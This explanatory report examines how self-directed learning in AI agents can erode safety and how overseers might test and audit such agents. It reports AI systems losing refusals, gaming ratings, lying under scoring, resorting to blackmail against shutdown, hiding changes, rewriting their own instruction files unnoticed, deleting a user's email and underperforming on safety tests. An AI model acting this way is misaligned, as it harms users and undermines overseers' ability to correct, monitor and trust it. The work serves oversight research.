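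Learning might speed up much more if agents could improve their own training methods, but the evidence so far suggests that they are not good at this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Newer models that already knew of the technique did better, but still did not match it. For now, agents seem more likely to choose good practice within a fixed method than to find a much faster method.

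### A faster general pace

AI has also been improving faster for reasons that have little to do with self-chosen practice. Before reinforcement learning, a language model is pretrained to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures for 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

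This acceleration may have ordinary causes. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but treats it as the default explanation.

Pretraining loss also misses the stage at which agents like Absolute Zero choose their tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Falling loss is therefore no evidence that self-directed learning works. Lower loss could still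 make such learning faster if better starting models gain more from practice, as the larger ones did in Absolute Zero and SPADE.

### Can a skill pass a danger line between two tests?

None of these studies measured how quickly a dangerous skill grows from day to day. The following calculation is an illustration with invented growth rates. It assumes that competence follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top:

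*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *p* is the agent's competence on day *t*, *t*₀ is the day it reaches 50%, and *r* is the growth rate per day. The time it takes to go from competence *a* to competence *b* is

time = [ln(*b* / (1 − *b*)) − ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))] / *r*

Going from 10% to 90% takes 2 × ln 9 / *r*, or about 4.4 / *r*. Going from 10% to 50% takes half as long, about 2.2 / *r*.

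Suppose the shop's customer-service agent is getting better at working out customers' home addresses from scraps of order data. Its overseers can detect the skill once it reaches 10% and want to stop it before it reaches 50%. If *r* is 0.1, they have 22 days to do so. If they test every 30 days, one test could miss the skill at 9%. By the next test, the skill would be at about 67%, having passed 50% a week earlier.

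The overseers also need time to run the test, understand the result and act on it. If that takes five days, the longest safe gap between tests is 2.2 / *r* − 5 days:

| Growth rate per day | From 10% to 90% | From 10% to 50% | Longest safe gap between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88 days | 44 days | 39 days |
| 0.1 | 44 days | 22 days | 17 days |
| 0.2 | 22 days | 11 days | 6 days |
| 0.4 | 11 days | 5.5 days | Half a day |
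| 0.8 | 5.5 days | 2.7 days | None |

Each time the growth rate doubles, the time between 10% and 50% halves, but the safe gap shrinks by more than half because the response still takes five days. If better targeting raised the growth rate from 0.1 to 0.15, the safe gap would fall from 17 days to less than 10. At a rate of 0.44 or more, no testing schedule is frequent enough, and the overseers would have to stop the agent learning while they test it. AI development as a whole may face a similar problem. AISI's *Technical primer* warns that automated research could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards.

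The agent's rule for choosing tasks can make it harder to predict when a skill will become dangerous. On an S-shaped curve, competence grows by *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*) per day, so growth at 50% competence is 2.8 times as fast as at 10%. SENTINEL chooses among its generated tasks in proportion to the same quantity, *p* × (1 − *p*). If a dangerous task were in such a pool, and growth were proportional to practice, the agent would also practise the task 2.8 times as often at 50% as at 10%, making growth 7.7 times as fast. An overseer who measured the growth rate at 10% and assumed an ordinary S-shaped curve would expect the agent to reach the danger line in 22 days, but it would get there in 12.

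Testing after a set amount of progress is safer than testing on a fixed schedule. On the S-shaped curve, the odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), grow by the same percentage every day. They grow ninefold, from 1/9 to 1, as the success rate rises from 10% to 50%. At a growth rate of 0.4, the odds grow sixteenfold in a week, so a weekly test could miss the whole rise. At 0.05, a weekly test would happen about six times during the rise, which may be more than the overseers need. If they test at 10% and then each time the odds double, the next tests will come at about 18%, 31% and 47%, however fast the agent learns. At the higher growth rate, these tests would be only days apart, so the agent would still have to stop learning until the overseers had the results.

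Progress triggers also suit learning that comes in bursts, like that of the Little-Zoo agent that stalled and later made rapid progress on growing carnivores. Tests scheduled by calendar would be just as frequent during the lull as during the burst. Some AI companies are considering a similar approach to developing new models. Kaplan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

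A progress trigger needs frequent measurements that take few resources, such as a few dozen attempts a day at the dangerous task. At a true success rate of 10%, an agent has a 12% chance of failing all of 20 attempts, but only a 1% chance of failing all of 44. Overseers also have to decide how many days of results to combine, the same choice Kanitscheider and colleagues faced when they measured learning progress. They found the smallest error with an intermediate period, because a short one mostly picks up noise and a long one reacts too late. Overseers have reason to prefer a shorter period than a trainer would, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary test, while a late alarm could come after the chance to act has passed.

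Skills that nobody thought to measure have no trigger, and practice on other tasks can improve them unnoticed, so overseers still need broad tests at fixed intervals as a backstop. They also need to repeat tests that the agent once failed, because a dangerous skill that has faded could come back. One of Kanitscheider and colleagues' agents, which practised only where it was improving, repeatedly forgot and relearned a large share of its items.

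## Does self-directed learning wear away safety training?

An agent can lose safe behaviour as it keeps learning, even if nobody attacks it and none of its practice material is harmful. This loss is called safety drift. Researchers have measured it in agents that update their weights, their memory or the way they organise their work. It is still unclear whether choosing its own tasks makes an agent drift faster.

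Drift is easy to confuse with two other problems. With drift, the shop's customer-service agent might forget what it was trained to refuse and start giving customers' home addresses to anyone who asks. It might instead learn to game its score, for instance by granting every refund because happy customers leave high ratings. Or it might form a new aim, such as keeping its access to the shop's systems, and pursue it in whatever job it has. More safety training could restore a forgotten refusal, but it would do little to stop the gaming if the scoring stayed the same. An agent with a new aim might behave well during the extra training and return to the aim afterwards.

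### How practice removes a safe habit

Suppose the shop wants its agent to check a customer's identity before changing an order, but the verifier's reward depends only on whether the order ends up correct. The agent attempts a task eight times and makes the check in four of them. All the customers are honest, but two of those checked lose patience and leave, so only two of the four attempts with the check succeed. All four without it succeed. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.5 with the check, 1 without it, and 0.75 overall. Training reinforces attempts that score above the overall average, so it makes the check less likely, even though nobody wanted the agent to drop it.

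*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". Memory can also weaken safety. In the design that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests, an agent saves interactions that earned good feedback and looks up similar ones when it makes new decisions, so a shortcut that once pleased a customer can guide what it does later.

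The rules for choosing tasks offer little protection for safety training. If an agent refuses a harmful request every time, its success rate on that refusal is 1, so the learnability reward for practising it is zero. A rule that rewards absolute learning progress would lead the agent to practise a refusal it was losing, but only if the goal space included that refusal and a verifier scored it. Absolute Zero's goal space contains only programming puzzles.

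Small losses can also add up before anyone notices. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* calculates that an agent losing 1% of its safe behaviour in each round of learning would lose about 40% in 50 rounds, since 0.99⁵⁰ is roughly 0.61. The 40% figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that every round removes the same share of the remaining safe behaviour and none restores any.

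### The misevolution experiments

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of measurements. It defines misevolution as self-improvement that has unintended and harmful results, and looks for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps through which the agent produces an answer). The table gives the main before-and-after results and the effect of a simple fix.

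| What changed | Model | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory of coding tasks | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| | | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| | | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
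| Memory of customer cases | Average of seven models | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

To study changes to a model's weights, Shao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from AgentGen, a system that invents environments and planning tasks. All of them became less safe. When the researchers repeated Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually, although the practice tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. They also tested SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising tasks based on its recent failures. After this practice, it followed harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on links to phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

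The Absolute Zero results are weaker evidence than they seem because those models started as base models, before the stage when developers usually teach refusals, and so had little safety training to lose. The Llama model is a better test because Meta had already trained it as an assistant. But further training of any kind may have weakened its safety. Shao and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary fine-tuning unintentionally did this to a model. A fair test of self-direction would train a second copy for just as long on similar tasks that people had chosen.

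In the first memory experiment, a coding agent worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and wrote down the strategies that helped. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 of them without the notes but only 87 with them, although its weights were the same. The prompt also differed between the two conditions. The original only described the model as a helpful coding assistant, while the new one added an instruction to use lessons from successful tasks to complete the current one. That instruction alone might discourage refusals, and a run with the same instruction but irrelevant notes would show how much.

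*SEABench* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole study, arguing that it does not establish that self-evolution caused the failures rather than chance or some other factor. Chance is unlikely to explain 72 lost refusals out of 160, but the other factors are a real concern. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace the cause more closely in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. They erase everything from a session except the agent's skill library, then give the agent harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method they tested had saved unsafe skills, and 15 repeated the harm in the new session. However, the agents' earlier tasks included malicious ones, so the experiment is good evidence that saved unsafe skills can cause harm in later sessions, but it does not show that harmless practice would produce such skills.

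The workflow result may not reflect any loss of caution in the model. AFlow, a search program, redesigned a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds to raise its test scores. The best design asked the model for three separate answers and combined them into one. If each answer had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the agent refused only when all three were refusals, the refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%. The measured rate was 5.6%. Three answers from one model are not fully independent, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how a harmless-looking step can remove most refusals. Shao and colleagues also found that the combining step favoured detailed answers. In one case it chose a program that actually communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

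To test how agents make and use tools, the researchers gave them 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first writes a tool for unpacking an archive, then has to unpack an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. About half of these failures came from flaws in the tool and the rest from careless use of a sound one. In a second test, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, producing 371 samples for agents to turn into tools. Of the six models tested, the one that refused most often rejected 7.28% of the samples, and two models rejected only one sample each. Neither test compares an agent before and after learning, so the results are evidence of poor security habits, not of drift.

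Shao and colleagues suggest three causes, all of them hypotheses:

- Safety training is shallow. Developers usually add it late, and later learning erodes it easily.
- Agents trust unvetted information too much, including their own past experience.
- Repeated feedback strengthens an agent's existing tendency to pursue goals and please users, until it neglects safety.

The attempted fixes give some support to the second idea. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, it recovered 12.5 of the 45 percentage points it had lost in refusals. Telling agents to check outside projects for safety raised refusals from 7.28% to 69.0% for one model and from 2.70% to 68.5% for another, so the models could often spot the danger once they looked for it. Adding a safety prompt to the workflow's combining step helped a little. When self-training had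 changed a model's weights, a short round of safety training afterward recovered only about three points. No fix fully restored the earlier level where there was one to compare with. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing every change before the agent keeps it.

### Learning to game the score

In the customer cases, the agent learned a shortcut from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three past failures. In one medical case, reassurance had worked well before, so the agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without a memory, none of the models did anything unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily misled and GPT-5 the least. Because the researchers wrote the memories by hand, these cases show how agents react to a misleading record, not how often they would build one.

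A simulated service agent built its own record over 100 conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable for the first 50, then became much less safe by the 60th. Between those points, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. The scoring was also part of the problem. In the instructions Shao and colleagues print for a simulated customer, a sales agent gets a high score only if it lies about a drone, so an agent that learned to lie under this rule would be responding to the scoring.

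When no verifier is available to check an agent's answers, some systems have the agent answer a question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. Citing earlier work, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that this can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong.

Suppose the shop's agent adds up a refund eight times. It gets $42 five times and the correct total, $40, three times. The majority vote gives each wrong answer a reward of 1 and each right answer 0. Training reinforces answers that score above the average, 0.625, so the wrong total becomes more likely and the right one less likely. Using more attempts per vote would make this worse. If the agent gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer wins about 79% of votes with 15 attempts and 98% with 101.

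The same method could weaken a model's refusals. If five of eight attempts comply with a request for a home address, the majority vote marks the three refusals as wrong. This is an inference from how the reward works, and Yu and colleagues do not test it. Absolute Zero avoids the problem because it uses Python to check answers.

They did test another possible judge, a separate language model. They collected 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge about which answer was better. Without written criteria, GPT-5.1 preferred the better answer 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%, when guessing would give 50%. With criteria, both reached 75%. An agent that practised against a judge without criteria could raise its score by writing longer or better-formatted answers. It would still have some room to do this against a judge with criteria, because that judge also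 makes errors.

### New aims and the "uh-oh moment"

The best-known evidence that self-directed learning might produce new aims is a passage in which the Llama version of Absolute Zero wrote about outsmarting machines and "less intelligent humans". The next sentence was "This is for the brains behind the future." Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They say that such text appeared "occasionally" and that they saw "several instances", which leaves the frequency unclear. They report it only for the Llama model.

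The model could have produced the passage without having any lasting aim. A base model is trained on a great deal of fiction about machines that outwit people, and it can reproduce that style when its reasoning strays from the task. Absolute Zero's reward also does not depend on the content of the reasoning, so if an odd passage happens to come before a correct answer, training makes the whole response more likely, including the odd passage. Yu and colleagues warn that self-play could amplify such reasoning. This is possible, but they quote the same passage, so their warning is not additional evidence.

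A lasting aim would have to affect what the model does. It should appear in different kinds of task and persist when the wording changes, and the model should sometimes pursue it even when doing so reduces its reward. Researchers could also count similar passages in the original Llama model and in versions saved during training. A steady rise in the count would be a reason to worry, especially if the tasks the model proposed also began to change.

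In tests where an AI agent faces a fictional dilemma, Anthropic's models have behaved in ways that look more purposeful. In one test, some models resorted to blackmail after learning that a company planned to shut them down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. But the prompt had given them a strong goal, and self-directed learning played no part. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training. They think that Claude, Anthropic's model, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from science fiction.

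### Does safety training carry over to new situations?

If safety training teaches general principles, it might survive an agent's move into unplanned tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the training. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the tests, in which an assistant always behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

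Training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice brought the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, even though these conversations looked quite unlike the tests. The resulting model also did better in a wider automated audit. Documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, helped too, especially when combined with stories about admirable AI characters. The combination cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

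Other recent work suggests the same. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also cites real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes new workplace simulations in which agents altered records and hid a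 code change. By then, the company had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

These accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues' training on test-like dilemmas generalised poorly, since it improved test results without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Their better methods show that broader effects are possible, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers still often fail to achieve them.

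Neither result covers a model that keeps training on tasks it chooses itself. Lindsey's remarks concern alignment training in general. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but people had chosen those practice tasks to teach harmlessness, so the training rewarded the behaviour that the researchers hoped to preserve. An agent practising refunds or programming puzzles would not be rewarded for harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to game its score in environments that encourage it.

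When Anthropic trained Claude 4, almost all of its safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, and this did not carry over well to agents that use tools. Kutasov and colleagues warn that companies' training for other skills is changing so quickly that standard safety examples may no longer be enough. A self-directed agent could create the same problem whenever it invented a new type of task.

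Shao and colleagues' models practised on self-generated tasks, but without the newer alignment training. No experiment has yet combined the two, though there is some reason to think that a model's earlier training would affect the result. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, then put them through identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. If self-chosen practice works similarly, the same programming puzzles could weaken refusals in one model and leave them intact in another.

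## How much of the learning can overseers see and audit?

If someone keeps the records, overseers can see nearly everything a self-directed agent practised, but much less of how the practice changed it. A task log doesn't record skills that changed as a side effect, and the agent's estimates of its own ability are least accurate for its newest skills. Overseers therefore have to use the records to decide what to test, and then test the agent itself.

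### What the agent leaves behind

| Record | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed tasks | Which skills the agent practised, in what order, and which it dropped | Effects on skills it did not practise |
| Success rates | How often it passed each practised task | Whether it was trying, and whether the verifier was right |
| Progress estimates | Which skill the agent is pursuing now, and how strongly | How accurate the estimates are |
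| Skill files and notes | The procedure itself, in words or code | Whether the agent uses it, and whether it helps |
| Weight checkpoints (saved copies of the model) | Any skill that someone thinks to test | Everything else, since nobody can read a skill off the weights |

An explicit progress rule makes it unusually easy to see which skill an agent is pursuing, because the log records it. In ordinary training, the weights shift towards whatever earns reward, and there is no record of which skill is growing. An agent that follows learning progress has to name a task and score it before practising. An entry for the shop's customer-service agent might list the task as late refunds, the progress as 0.20 and the share of practice as 44%. An overseer who reads it can start writing tests for late refunds the same day, but can't tell from the score what the skill is for. Pappalardo and colleagues'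 system comes closer to recording a purpose, because it stores each goal's downstream value separately, along with links to the goals it would help.

Overseers can also check whether the agent follows its rule. In the earlier example, the shop agent spent 4% of its practice on refunds to a closed card, all of it chosen at random. One such attempt in the log is no sign of a problem, since an overseer would expect about four in 100 choices. If the log showed 15, the chance of seeing at least that many would be about 1 in 90,000 if the agent were following the rule. Either the log is incomplete or something other than the documented rule is choosing the tasks.

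This check is harder when the agent invents its tasks. Absolute Zero's log would contain thousands of short programs, and someone would have to sort them into skills before anyone could tell much from the log about what the agent was learning. SENTINEL's records are easier to read because Kimi-K3 describes each of another model's mistakes in words, though these descriptions could be wrong.

A learning system also tends to keep only the data it needs for learning, which is less than an auditor needs. MAGELLAN trains its estimator on the latest 5,000 attempts, or 1% of a full training run in Little-Zoo. That is enough for choosing the next goal, but an auditor who arrived at the end would also need the other 99%, so overseers need to arrange for permanent copies of all attempts before learning starts.

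*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* offers a useful outline for such a log, splitting each round of learning into the attempt, the feedback, the candidate changes, the selected change and the resulting agent. The rejected candidates can be informative, although they are easy to throw away. Suppose the shop's agent drafts ten notes about refunds, and only one omits the date check. The system keeps that one because it led to the happiest customers. On its own, the saved note looks like an isolated slip, but the full set of drafts shows that the selection process favours skipping the check, so it will probably select a similar note again.

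Skill files are the easiest records to inspect. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) compares 35 representative methods, and in 31 of them people can read the stored skills as text. Three others store skills in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and one mixes text and weights. Li lists only behavioural tests for checking skills stored in weights. The share of methods with readable skills would be lower among self-directed learners in general, because the survey excludes most methods that only train weights.

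Auditors can read every skill file and still misjudge what an agent has learned. Li names ten operations that change a skill library, including merging, splitting, pruning and re-ranking. Re-ranking can change which skill the agent finds first without altering any file's text, so an auditor who compared only the text would miss it. Usage counts are also a poor measure of ability. Li cites a benchmark, SkillFlow-Bench, in which agents could use their saved skills often without benefiting much. Tests in the field usually measure an agent's final performance rather than how its library changed along the way, so little has been published about reading these histories.

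### How accurate are the agent's own estimates?

MAGELLAN provides a rare measurement of how well an agent can judge itself. Every 5,000 training episodes, Gaven and colleagues compared the agent's predicted success rate with its real one on goals it had never practised. They did the same for the methods based on expert groups and on a separate record for each practised goal. The table shows the average error over training, where 0.10 means that a prediction was wrong by ten percentage points:

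| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Expert groups | Record of practised goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

MAGELLAN's estimates have a small error on average, but the error grows with task difficulty. It is 30 times as large for carnivore tasks, which the agent learned last, as for grasping tasks. The estimates are therefore worst for the skills an overseer knows least about.

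This average gives the four types of goal equal weight, but the game has 160 grasping goals for every carnivore goal. Weighted by the number of goals, the average error falls to about 0.02. A company could truthfully report that its agent's self-estimates were wrong by two percentage points on average, even if the estimates for its most advanced skill were wrong by 30.

Overestimating an agent's ability at a dangerous skill leads to an unnecessary test, while underestimating it could let the skill go unnoticed. MAGELLAN mostly made the safer error on carnivore goals, overestimating how well the agent's practice would carry over to new ones. However, Gaven and colleagues found that it had placed a few achievable carnivore goals among the impossible ones, so an overseer who tested only the skills with high estimates would have skipped them.

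The method in the final column tracks only the goals an agent has practised and estimates a success rate of zero for every other goal. Its error on those other goals is therefore the agent's real success rate. For example, it rates the agent as unable to grasp objects that the agent grasps 98% of the time. Its result for carnivores is perfect only because agents trained with this method never learned to grow one. Auditors would make the same mistake if they assumed that an agent lacks every skill missing from its task log.

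MAGELLAN may also give some advance notice of the next skill. Gaven and colleagues drew maps of how its language model represents the goals, in which similar goals lie close together. When the agent had mastered grasping but not yet the plant goals, the plant goals had already formed a cluster near the region of high predicted success. Herbivore and carnivore goals were still scattered among the impossible ones, so the map gave notice of only the next skill. The maps are two-dimensional simplifications of a far more complicated space, and the game has only four types of skill, so it is uncertain how well the approach would work for an agent with thousands.

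Overseers can't simply replace the agent's estimates with their own measurements, because that would take too many test attempts. To get a reliable reference in one experiment, Gaven and colleagues tested each of five groups of goals 2,048 times after every 1,000 training episodes. Over 50,000 episodes, that is 512,000 test attempts, or about ten per training episode. MAGELLAN's estimates needed no extra attempts. A sensible compromise is for overseers to use the agent's estimates to help choose which skills to test, while reserving some tests for skills the agent rates near zero.

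### Changes that leave no entry

The largest gap in a task log is transfer, the effect of practising one skill on other skills. In the week the shop's agent got better at refusing late refunds, its competence at address changes fell from 0.80 to 0.66. If the agent had practised only refunds, the log would contain hundreds of refund attempts and nothing about addresses. A log can also miss improvements. Absolute Zero's logs would list only programming puzzles, although its models also became much better at mathematics.

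An agent can also change outside its training loop. OpenClaw is a program for running personal AI agents on a user's computer. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), each agent has a folder of eight text files, including SOUL.md, which researchers vary to give agents different personalities. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from the research group Bau Lab, explains that the agent can edit any of these files and that OpenClaw inserts SOUL.md into the prompt whenever the agent wakes up. An edit to SOUL.md therefore takes effect at the next wake-up, without a training run or new release that overseers could review.

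Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new behavioural instructions to its own SOUL.md. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. If the agent woke about every 30 minutes, the interval mentioned in Bau Lab's guide, it would have started up around 670 times in that period. Sheth and colleagues take the account second-hand from CrewClaw's guide to agent permissions, so it is better evidence that such an edit can happen than of the details of this case.

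Other evidence makes the story plausible. ClawHub, a public registry of OpenClaw add-ons, lists *Self-Improving Agent v3*, which advertises a nightly job that rewrites the agent's files with new lessons. Users can therefore install this behaviour without the agent having to come up with it. The registry had flagged the add-on as suspicious, and it had only 111 downloads. The operator of an agent called MJ Rathbun wrote that they could not tell which version of the model had added or changed some lines in its files, including "Don't stand down". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* denied all its agents permission to edit SOUL.md because of concern about this kind of drift.

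Overseers can easily find changes to a text file once they look, but changes in an agent's working memory may be gone by then. Sheth and colleagues report that an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's email after the program had shortened a long conversation to save space and dropped an instruction to ask first. Comparing the instruction files would probably have shown nothing wrong. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* logs every time the program shortens a conversation, because an agent's behaviour can change suddenly at that point even if its settings stay the same.

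### Can overseers rely on what the agent writes and how hard it tries?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers often use it to understand a choice. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which a second AI model reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. Written reasoning may therefore become a weaker guide to why an agent chose a task.

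This makes explicit selection rules more valuable. If the shop's agent picks its next task with a formula, the formula and its inputs determine the choice, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, instead uses a language model to choose what to learn next. The model's output may include a reason, such as needing stone tools to mine iron, but an overseer can't recalculate the choice from that reason to check whether it is true. Overseers of such an agent have to rely more on what it practises over time than on its stated reasons.

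Success rates have a similar weakness, because a model may perform below its ability without disclosing it. Suppose the shop's agent settles 30% of disputes in ordinary practice, but only 20% when the same disputes are labelled as a safety test. An auditor who saw only the safety test results would underestimate the agent's ability.

The agent's self-estimates would not correct the error. MAGELLAN learns to predict the results of attempts, so if an agent held back on some type of task, the estimator would learn to predict failure there and would appear accurate. Overseers can look for underperformance by presenting the same work in different ways, but small gaps take many attempts to detect. A standard statistical test would need about 290 disputes under each label to detect the gap between 20% and 30% four times out of five. AISI has run an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting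 underperformance.

### An audit in six steps

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A self-directed learner blurs these stages, because it may become a different agent after release. Whether company staff or outside assessors do the work, an audit of a month's learning by the shop's agent could follow this order:

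1. Reconstruct the curriculum. The auditors list every task the agent practised, with its scores and success rates. They check that the choices fit the selection rule and that the logged attempts account for all the computing time spent on training.
2. Test skills near those practised. The agent spent much of the month refusing late refunds, so the auditors try valid refunds, exchanges and requests for store credit.
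3. Test skills the agent never practised. These include dangerous skills, such as working out home addresses from order data, and requests that the agent was originally trained to refuse.
4. Compare checkpoints. For any surprising result, the auditors run the same test on copies of the agent saved before and during the month.
5. Trace the change to its source. They look for the task, note or edit that came just before it.
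6. Undo the change and retest. They remove the suspected cause, test the agent, let it resume learning and test it again.

The auditors start with the curriculum because it shows where skills are most likely to have changed. They compare checkpoints after the other tests because the comparison takes more attempts, as the arithmetic below shows. They leave undoing until last because it can destroy evidence, so they should copy the weights, files and logs before changing anything.

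Overseers should also run every test on a copy of the agent that cannot learn. Otherwise, an agent that makes 60 attempts at finding home addresses during an audit could learn the skill from that practice. Even if it isn't trained on the attempts, an agent that saves notes might store what it learned from them.

The hardest part is deciding which skills to test among those the agent never practised, since nobody can list them all. As a direction for research, Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could generate varied and difficult test cases, and that the tests should evolve along with the agent, but they do not try this themselves. In the shop, a second model could invent tasks, a verifier could score the agent's attempts, and the second model could then write more tasks like those where the agent did surprisingly well. This would work much like a self-chosen curriculum, except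 that it would search for skills instead of building them. It would also share some limits of self-directed learning, because it could explore only tasks that a model can generate and a verifier can score.

### How many attempts does a test need?

An agent that can do something only occasionally will often fail every attempt in a short test. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is

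chance of missing the skill = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a skill shows in 5% of attempts, an audit of 20 attempts has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing it. With 60 attempts, the chance falls to 5% (0.95⁶⁰).

| True success rate | Missed with 20 attempts | Missed with 60 attempts | Missed with 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | Almost never |
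| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% |

Rare successes can matter a great deal if the agent can fail without penalty. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it needs about 3 / *p* attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that finds a customer's address in one attempt out of 100 would probably find it if it could try 300 times.

Auditors need more attempts per skill when they test for several skills. Suppose the agent has ten dangerous skills, each with a 5% chance of appearing in any one attempt, and the auditors make 60 attempts at each. They have about a 5% chance of missing any given skill but a 38% chance of missing at least one of the ten. They would need 103 attempts per skill to reduce that 38% to 5%.

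The formula assumes attempts are independent, but 60 attempts at the same question may all fail because of one confusing phrase. Sixty versions of the question would usually reveal more. Verifiers also make mistakes. If a verifier wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, 60 attempts at a skill the agent doesn't have will produce at least one apparent success 45% of the time. A person should therefore read the apparent successes before anyone raises the alarm.

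Measuring a change in a skill takes more attempts than finding the skill. Suppose the success rate on a dangerous task rose from 5% to 15% during the month. If the auditors ran 60 attempts on each checkpoint, they would expect three successes on the old one and nine on the new one. Differences of that size occur by chance fairly often, so a standard statistical test would confirm the rise less than half the time. The auditors would need about 140 attempts on each checkpoint to confirm it four times out of five.

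### Tracing a change to its source

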